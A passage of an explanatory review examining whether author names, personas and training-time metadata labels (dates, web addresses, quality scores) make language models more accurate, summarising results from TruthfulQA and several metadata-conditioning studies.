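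| Prompting, trained writers | 0.16 | about 29% | 0.13 | about 27% |
| Prompting, general readers | 1.06 | about 51% | 1.82 | about 57% |
| Fine-tuning, trained writers | 8.16 | 74% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Fine-tuning, general readers | 16.65 | 80% | 5.42 | 70% |

The study can't show whether adding an author's name improves a model's prose, because every prompt included one. But it suggests that the benefit of a name is limited, since trained readers usually preferred the human writers' work even when the prompt also included 20 excerpts and a description of the style. Fine-tuning the models on the author's books reversed that preference.

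The two conditions also use different models and authors, which could explain part of the gap in the table. Comparisons within each author show a similar pattern, though. Fine-tuning raised the share of readers who preferred the AI passage for 29 of 30 authors on style and 24 of 30 on quality. The median gains were 34.2 percentage points for style and 13.4 for quality.

Prompting may have worked less well because the models' default style partly remained when they were asked to write like someone else. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The passages it scored as most AI-like did worst with trained readers, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that relationship.

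General readers slightly preferred this style to the human writing, but they agreed with one another very little (κ = 0.08 on quality, where 0 means no more agreement than chance). Whether naming a famous author raises judged quality would therefore depend on who is judging.

### Professor Smith and the blogger

The best-documented effect of an attributed author on truthfulness comes from GPT-3, released in 2020. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested the largest GPT-3 model on the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA*, using several prompts. One was the Professor Smith prompt, another presented the answers as a blog post by "Alex9137", and a third contained a conspiracy theorist's answers to other questions.

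An answer counts as true if it states nothing false, so "I have no comment" counts as true. Lin and colleagues therefore also judged whether each answer was informative.

| Prompt | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (ordinary trivia questions) | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| None | 28.9% | 94.0% | 23.4% |
| Online chat between two users | 47.5% | 75.0% | 23.3% |
| Blog post by "Alex9137" | 35.7% | 86.9% | 24.0% |
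| Professor Smith | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| Conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

(Andreas gives a starting point of about 38% for the professor's gain, but the original results give 20.4% with the default prompt.)

The professor's prompt nearly tripled the share of true answers, but the share that were both true and informative rose by only 3.2 percentage points, or about 26 questions. Most of the additional true answers gave no information. Such replies rose from about 2% of all answers to about 37%. In the prompt, Professor Smith had instructions to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, and GPT-3 seems mainly to have followed the second instruction.

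This can still be useful, because the share of informative but false answers fell from about 79% to 42%, and a user may prefer no answer to a wrong one. But the result shows the effect of an instruction to be cautious, not that a professor's name gave the model better access to facts. The anonymous blogger prompt produced slightly more answers that were both true and informative than the professor prompt did.

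The way Lin and colleagues chose the questions also puts the default prompt at a disadvantage. To produce 437 of the 817 questions, they tested drafts on this same model with this same prompt and dropped the ones it consistently answered correctly. A different prompt would probably score higher on those questions even if it were no better in general. On the 380 questions they did not filter, the average truth score still rose from 0.284 with the default prompt to 0.595 with the professor prompt. This increase is smaller than on the full set, but it shows that filtering does not explain all of the improvement.

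The conspiracy theorist prompt lowered the share of true and informative answers by 7.3 points, more than twice the gain from the professor prompt. As with expert and ignorant personas, the bad source had the larger effect. The conspiracy theorist prompt also included examples of false answers, so the model could copy that pattern as well as infer the author.

Developers soon began to build this kind of prompt into the model. Lin and colleagues added results for an Anthropic model trained to behave as if its prompt always encouraged helpful, honest and harmless answers. Among the largest versions of this model, truthfulness on a multiple-choice form of the test increased with size, whereas without that training, larger versions were less truthful, as with GPT-3. A user who adds a careful professor to such a model's prompt is asking for something its training already encourages.

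### Can a model infer a truthful author?

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed a reason why such prompts could work. On their account, authors fall into groups, and the members of a group share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. One group is mostly truthful and another mostly untruthful. In symbols, with g for the group, a for the author and x for the text:

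P(x) = Σ P(g) × P(a | g) × P(x | a), summed over all groups and authors.

A model that learned this structure could use the context to infer which group the author belongs to, then apply what it has learned about that group to a topic it has no examples of the author writing about. For example, a careful answer about vaccines in the context would make a careful answer about the climate more likely.

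The first test used Alpaca, an early open instruction-tuned model. Before Alpaca answered a TruthfulQA question, a linear classifier applied to its internal state could partly predict whether the answer would be true, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 65%. The classifier did no better than chance on the instruction that came before every question, and improved as the model processed the question.

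Joshi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model infers a type of author from the question. But the readout could also be detecting questions that Alpaca finds difficult or, as they note, ones that contain a false assumption. They also found that the readout beat chance in all but one of the six largest categories, so it wasn't relying on the topic alone.

In the second test, they fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the other 164. An automatic judge rated 39% of its answers true before this training and 74% after. Training on false answers reduced the figure to 10%. The test questions concerned different facts from the training questions, so the model had not simply learned the answers. Training on ordinary trivia didn't help, which suggests practice at answering questions didn't cause the improvement either.

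Part of the gain might come from the model learning to answer "no", which is often right on TruthfulQA because, according to a footnote, many of the questions contain a false assumption. On 83 misconception questions from another source, human judges rated 54% of answers as true before the training and 59% after it, a difference well within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered the score on those questions to 31%. The evidence that untruthfulness spreads to new questions is therefore stronger than the evidence that truthfulness does.

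The third set of experiments most closely resembles putting an author's name in a prompt. Joshi and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic equations that each begin with a label for the author. Every operation has a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one that unreliable authors use, such as subtraction. In that case, 3 and 2 give 5 for some authors and 1 for others.

Four of the seven authors never used one of the four operations in the training data. The researchers asked what the network would predict when one of these authors used it:

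- In the first version of the data, other authors were either truthful about nearly everything or false about nearly everything. The network gave true answers for the most truthful of the four authors and false answers for the least truthful one.
- In the second version, each of the other authors was truthful about a different pair of operations. The network now gave false answers even for the most truthful of the four. The most similar author it had seen using the missing operation had got it wrong.

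The effect of a truthful author's name can therefore carry over to new topics, but only if the training data contain a recognisable group of truthful authors. On this account, a respected physicist's name would improve answers about medicine only if reliable physicists and reliable doctors write in similar ways.

The network also seemed to compute both answers before giving one. Linear readouts recovered the true answer for 92% to 100% of equations and the false answer for 79% to 96%, depending on the author, compared with less than 50% for the answer to an unrelated operation. If large language models do the same, an author cue could switch them from a false answer to a true one they have already computed.

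This is easier in the toy setting than it would be in practice because each equation has an explicit label, the true and false answers are equally easy to calculate, and reliable authors agree about almost everything. Joshi and colleagues use the BBC and the CDC, the American public health agency, as examples of truthful sources, but they didn't test the effect of putting either name in a prompt.

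### Fame, subject and style

The evidence on eminent names is most limited for accuracy. Andrey Petrov's is the only name in these tests that researchers chose for the person's reputation for good work, added to a prompt without changing anything else, and evaluated with an objective measure of the output. That comparison covers one programming task and 50 suggestions from a 2021 tool. The chess test with ten players measured imitation, and the test with 50 writers changed much more than the name. Pham and Cunningham changed the setting and the audience as well as the speaker when they had Jerome Powell give economic figures.

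A famous name also indicates a subject. "A proof by Emmy Noether" suggests abstract algebra as well as good mathematics, so the hint about the topic might be what improves the answer, as with the specialised personas that Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues tested. Researchers could keep the topic roughly constant by comparing her name with that of a little-known algebraist, and could use an invented name to measure the effect of including any byline at all.

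Fame may also be a poor guide to accuracy. Writers imitate, quote and misquote famous people more than obscure ones, so a larger share of the text that follows a famous name may be by someone else. A prompt formatted like a fact-checked reference work might produce more reliable answers than one that names a celebrated author, but none of these studies compared the two.

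## Do these cues work better when models are trained on labelled text?

A date in a text is weak evidence of when somebody wrote it. Novels include dates decades ahead, historians quote old letters, and news articles mention earlier years. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) counted the years mentioned in a collection of news articles. About 3.9% of sentences mentioned a year between 2010 and 2018, but only 2.1% mentioned the year of publication, so only a little over half of the sentences with a year in that range gave the right one. Dates after the training cutoff are even less reliable, because every training document with such a date is a forecast, a story or a mistake.

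*Metadata conditioning* might make these cues work better. Developers label each training document with its true date, source or quality, and users can then choose the label they want. Researchers have tested all three kinds of label, mostly on small base models. Labels give somewhat more control than the same words do in an ordinary model, but the gains in accuracy are small. No test shows that a label can make a model produce knowledge of events after its training data, or write anything better than the best text in that data.

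### The proposal to label every document

Hubinger and colleagues suggested labelling all training text with its date and web address. In their preferred format, the date and address appear in random order between special markers, and the label is placed at a random point in the text. A user could then ask for an article with a reliable website's address and a date in 2050. Because a label can appear anywhere, a user could also start one after any passage and have the model complete it, which would show the date and source the model has inferred.

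A story written in 2015 and set in 2050 contains the year 2050, but its label gives 2015. After many such examples, a model should learn that the label gives the time of writing and that dates in the text often don't. A 2050 date on the label would not rule out fiction, since people will presumably still write novels then, but the web address can distinguish a fiction site from a research forum.

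Hubinger and colleagues had several doubts about their own proposal. A label is still only an observation, and somebody could fake it or get it wrong. Even rare errors matter for future dates. As an invented example, suppose a model expects 100 documents in every 100 million to carry the year 2050 by mistake, and one to come from 2050. The chance that a document labelled 2050 is genuine would then be

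1 / (1 + 100) ≈ 1%.

Hubinger and colleagues therefore wanted developers to commit to using only true labels in training, and hoped that users could overcome any remaining doubt by adding more evidence to the prompt. False labels in a prompt should do no harm as long as they never enter the training data. But they conceded that this is "not bulletproof", because a model that has learned that people write prompts with made-up labels could still treat a labelled prompt as one of these.

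Their alternative was to train on text in chronological order, so that the model always predicts text later than anything it has seen. The difficulty is choosing the time gap between batches. Long gaps leave only a few chances to train the model to predict the future, while short gaps only train it to predict a little way ahead.

### Training with the year

Dhingra and colleagues used date labels before this proposal. They took T5, a Google model that fills in gaps in text, and trained it further on a million news articles from each year between 2010 and 2018, with names and dates as the gaps. They trained one version with the year at the start of each example, as in "year: 2014", and another on the same text without the year. They also trained nine separate models, one for each year.

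They tested the models on filling gaps in other news articles and on statements about facts that change, such as which football club Cristiano Ronaldo plays for. The table shows the models' F1 scores for word overlap.

| Training | News, 2010–18 | News, 2019–20 | Changing facts, 2010–18 | Changing facts, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 30.6 | 27.8 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| One model per year | 33.4 | 26.7 | 28.5 | 21.8 |
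| Year label | 32.1 | 29.5 | 29.6 | 22.2 |

For the years the training covered, the label raised both scores by 1.5 points. Larger models benefited more. For facts that change over time, across all years, the label lowered the smallest model's score by 0.2 points and raised the largest model's by 2.1.

These gains are modest given the labelled model's advantage. The unlabelled model apparently did not receive the year with the question, so it couldn't tell which period's answer to give. For Theresa May's position in 2014, it answered prime minister, while the labelled model correctly answered home secretary. The scores therefore don't show whether a learned label works better than a year typed into the question.

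For 2019 and 2020, the label raised scores by 1.7 points on news and 2.4 on changing facts. Dhingra and colleagues found that none of the models could predict the facts that changed after the training period. The label only made the model more likely to keep giving answers that were still correct. In one of their examples, the labelled model placed Nigel Farage in the Brexit Party in 2019, the year the party launched, but it had probably been trained on text about the party, because T5's original training data included web pages collected in April 2019.

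The label helped the model judge which facts were likely to go out of date. The researchers took statements that each model had completed correctly for 2018, changed the year to dates from 2019 to 2029, and tracked the model's confidence in the 2018 answer. All the models became less confident, but the labelled model's confidence fell faster for facts that had changed before. The unlabelled models also received the year, typed at the start of the statement, so the comparison was fair, and the learned label worked better than the typed date.

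A second test used 86 statements about the future, such as where the Space Needle or the NBA All-Star Game will be in a given year. The labelled model's uncertainty about permanent facts, such as the Space Needle's location, stayed roughly level until 2022 and then began to rise, even though these facts are no less certain in later years. The label therefore helped for only a few years past the training data. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and warn that such a small set is probably biased.

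Fine-tuning on shifted years can also change which year a model treats as the present, and developers can train other behaviours to depend on the year. A date can therefore control a model's behaviour once training has linked the two.

### Training with web addresses

Collections of web pages usually record each document's web address, so the address is easier to obtain than the document's true date. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the website before each training document. Wikipedia, the Guardian and a large fan fiction site were among the most common sources, so the labels separated news from stories. They gave the model the labels as input but did not train it to predict them.

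The researchers used labelled text for the first 90% of training and plain text for the last 10%, which they call the cooldown. The cooldown matters because most prompts have no label. A model trained only on labelled text averaged 50.3% on ten standard tests when given no label, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model.

With the cooldown, the labelled model with 1.6 billion weights averaged 56.7% after training on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model of the same size needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third. The gain in score was smaller at other sizes, at 0.2 points for a model with 600 million weights and 0.6 points for models with 3 billion and 8 billion.

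Gao and colleagues trained each model only once because of the cost. To estimate how much scores vary by chance, they repeated the last tenth of one ordinary model's training on three different sets of data. The average score had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. But the three versions shared the first nine-tenths of their training, so two complete runs could differ by more.

They also replaced each website's name with a random string and got the same average of 56.7%. The savings therefore come from knowing which documents share a source, and the model doesn't need to understand the name. The name matters more to a user who wants to control the output, because nobody could guess which random string stands for a reliable encyclopedia, or invent a new string that suggests a good source.

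### Choosing an address

After training, Gao and colleagues tested whether the choice of web address changes the model's answers. They gave the labelled model four tests without worked examples, with either no address, the address of 4chan (an anonymous message board known for offensive posts) or the address of Fact Monster (a trivia site).

| Address in the prompt | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
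|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| 4chan | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| Fact Monster | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

The good source raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 points and the bad source lowered it by 1.7. With expert and ignorant personas, by contrast, the bad cue usually had the larger effect. The difference may be because this base model had not been trained to give accurate answers by default, so a good cue could improve its accuracy more.

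Fact Monster's address also signals that quiz questions will follow. Worked examples do the same, and when the prompts included five of them, a well-chosen address helped much less, raising the labelled model's average from 56.7% to 57.2%. For this comparison, the researchers made up an address for each kind of test, such as a quiz site called "factquizmaster". They did this without trial and error, so they did not pick the best cue after seeing the scores.

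An ordinary model's score rose from 55.7% to 55.8% with the same addresses. This is the most direct comparison between a learned label and the same words used as an ordinary prompt cue. It favours the label by 0.4 points, but that difference is uncertain. Most of it came from three of the ten tests. On the other seven, the addresses had similar effects on the two models, with average gains of about 0.2 points for the ordinary model and 0.4 for the labelled one.

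Labels had a clearer effect on tone. The researchers had each model write 4,096 passages and scored them with a program that detects offensive comments. Starting with Wikipedia's address lowered the average score for both models, but lowered the labelled model's more. An ordinary model can presumably respond to the address because web addresses also appear in ordinary text.

All of these results come from base models. Gao and colleagues did not study how labels interact with later training, so it is unknown whether an address would still have these effects in an instruction-tuned assistant.

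### Labels for preferred text

A label can also mark quality directly. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) had a program score every sentence or line of code in the training data. They put one marker before each segment that passed a threshold and another before each segment that failed. The model still learned from the bad text, but the researchers prompted it with the marker for good text when they used it to write.

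The experiments used models with 124 million weights, with separate versions for offensive language, personal information and Python code that breaks a style guide. The average score for offensive language fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with labels. Labelling worked best when it started early. For personal information, the score was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 with labels only in the second half and 0.0023 with labels only in the last tenth.

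The same programs labelled the training text and scored the output, so part of the improvement may reflect bad text that the programs fail to detect. The rest of the prompt can also weaken the label's effect. When another model wrote prompts designed to produce bad text, the scores rose over all ten rounds of the search, with no clear sign of levelling off. But they stayed well below an ordinary model's scores for offensive language and personal information, in places by a factor of about ten.

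A model trained on quality labels learns whatever the scoring program measured, which may not be the quality a user wants. In the code experiments, the marker for good code meant only that a line followed the style guide. The model trained with this marker broke the guide less often than an ordinary model, but it solved fewer HumanEval programming problems.

### When labels fail

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) used models with 1.5 billion weights to compare three kinds of label: the document's full web address, its topic and format, and a classifier's score from 0 to 5 for its educational value. They mixed labelled and plain text in a ratio of nine to one throughout training.

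The table shows average accuracy over nine tests with five worked examples. For the last column, the researchers chose labels that suited each test. The quality label was always 5.

| Label in training | No label in the prompt | Chosen label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | not tested |
| Web address | 47.8% | 48.3% |
| Topic and format | 46.7% | 47.5% |
| Quality score | 46.6% | 47.0% |

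Of these labels, the quality score is most like a request for a better author, and it helped least. Setting it to 5 raised the average by 0.4 points, nearly all of it from one test, CommonsenseQA. Even there, the model scored 44.3%, slightly below the ordinary model's 45.1%. The effect may be small because the training collection, FineWeb-Edu, consists of pages already selected for educational value, so their scores varied less. The researchers report no result for a low score, which would have shown whether the model responded to the label's value or only to the presence of a label.

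Only the web address made training more efficient. With it, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. But the gain disappeared when the prompts had no worked examples (46.9% against 46.7%). Adding the quality score to the address lowered the average with worked examples to 46.1%, below the ordinary model's. Fan and colleagues suggest that the two labels gave conflicting signals about how to group the documents.

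*Beyond URLs* (2025) also tested Gao and colleagues' method, with a cooldown at the end, and found no gain over ordinary training. The two groups used different data, models and testing software, any of which could explain the different results. They also disagree about which part of the web address matters. *Beyond URLs* reports that the website's name alone helps less than the full address, which often reveals the topic as well. Gao and colleagues found almost no difference between the two (56.7% and 56.8%).

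Labels can also make a model worse at working out a text's source for itself. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with artificial text. They generated strings of symbols from 32 grammars, which differ in five yes-or-no choices. A label could reveal none, one, three or all five choices. Half of the training strings had the label and half had a blank in its place. The model then had to complete a string correctly without a label.

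When the model saw only the first five symbols, it succeeded 81% of the time after training without labels, 7% after training with three choices labelled, and 0% after training with all five labelled. When it saw 25 symbols, it succeeded 88% of the time after training with three choices labelled, compared with 82% after training without labels.

The explanation uses the same reasoning as the conditioning argument. To continue a text x without a label, a model has to average over every possible label j:

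P(continuation | x) = Σ P(continuation | x, j) × P(j | x).

Training with labels makes it easier for a model to learn how each kind of text continues, because the model is given the label during training. But the model gets less practice at inferring the label from the text. That inference is easy only when the prompt is long, which may explain why Fan and colleagues saw gains only in prompts with worked examples.

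Higuchi and colleagues also found that labelled training reduced the average prediction error only when the prompt included a label. If the same holds for real text, a user of such a model would do better to set the label than to hint at the source in a sentence or two. A label-trained model might respond less to a short typed cue than an ordinary model would. However, the labels in this study were always correct and described the grammar exactly, whereas a real web address gives much less information about the text that follows.

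### Asking for more than the training data contain

Hubinger and colleagues wanted to use labels to elicit text that nobody had yet written. Of these studies, only the one by Dhingra and colleagues gave an ordered label a value beyond its training range and checked the answers against later facts. The quality labels all stayed within the training range. A score of 5 was the top of the existing scale, and the marker for good text covered everything that passed the threshold. The invented quiz sites had new addresses, but nothing suggests that these signalled better answers than the addresses of real quiz sites would.

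One technique does push a model further than the label alone. Fan and colleagues compared the score that the model gives each possible next token with and without the label, then exaggerated the difference:

adjusted score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label).

With γ = 1, this is the same as using the label normally. The researchers mostly used γ = 1.5, so if a label raises a token's score from 2 to 3, the adjusted score is 3.5. They report that topic and format labels steered the output effectively, although these labels had not made training faster.

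The formula for exaggerating a quality label only amplifies whatever distinguishes high-scoring pages from the rest, which could be an educational tone as easily as accuracy, so the output won't necessarily be better than the best training text. Fan and colleagues considered their models too weak to test on written answers to exam questions, so they had GPT-4o rate continuations of 50 passages about health and history. Their experiment therefore can't settle whether exaggeration makes answers more accurate. A more informative test would be to train a model only on documents with scores up to 3, set the label to 5, and check whether it solves problems that it fails with the label at 3.
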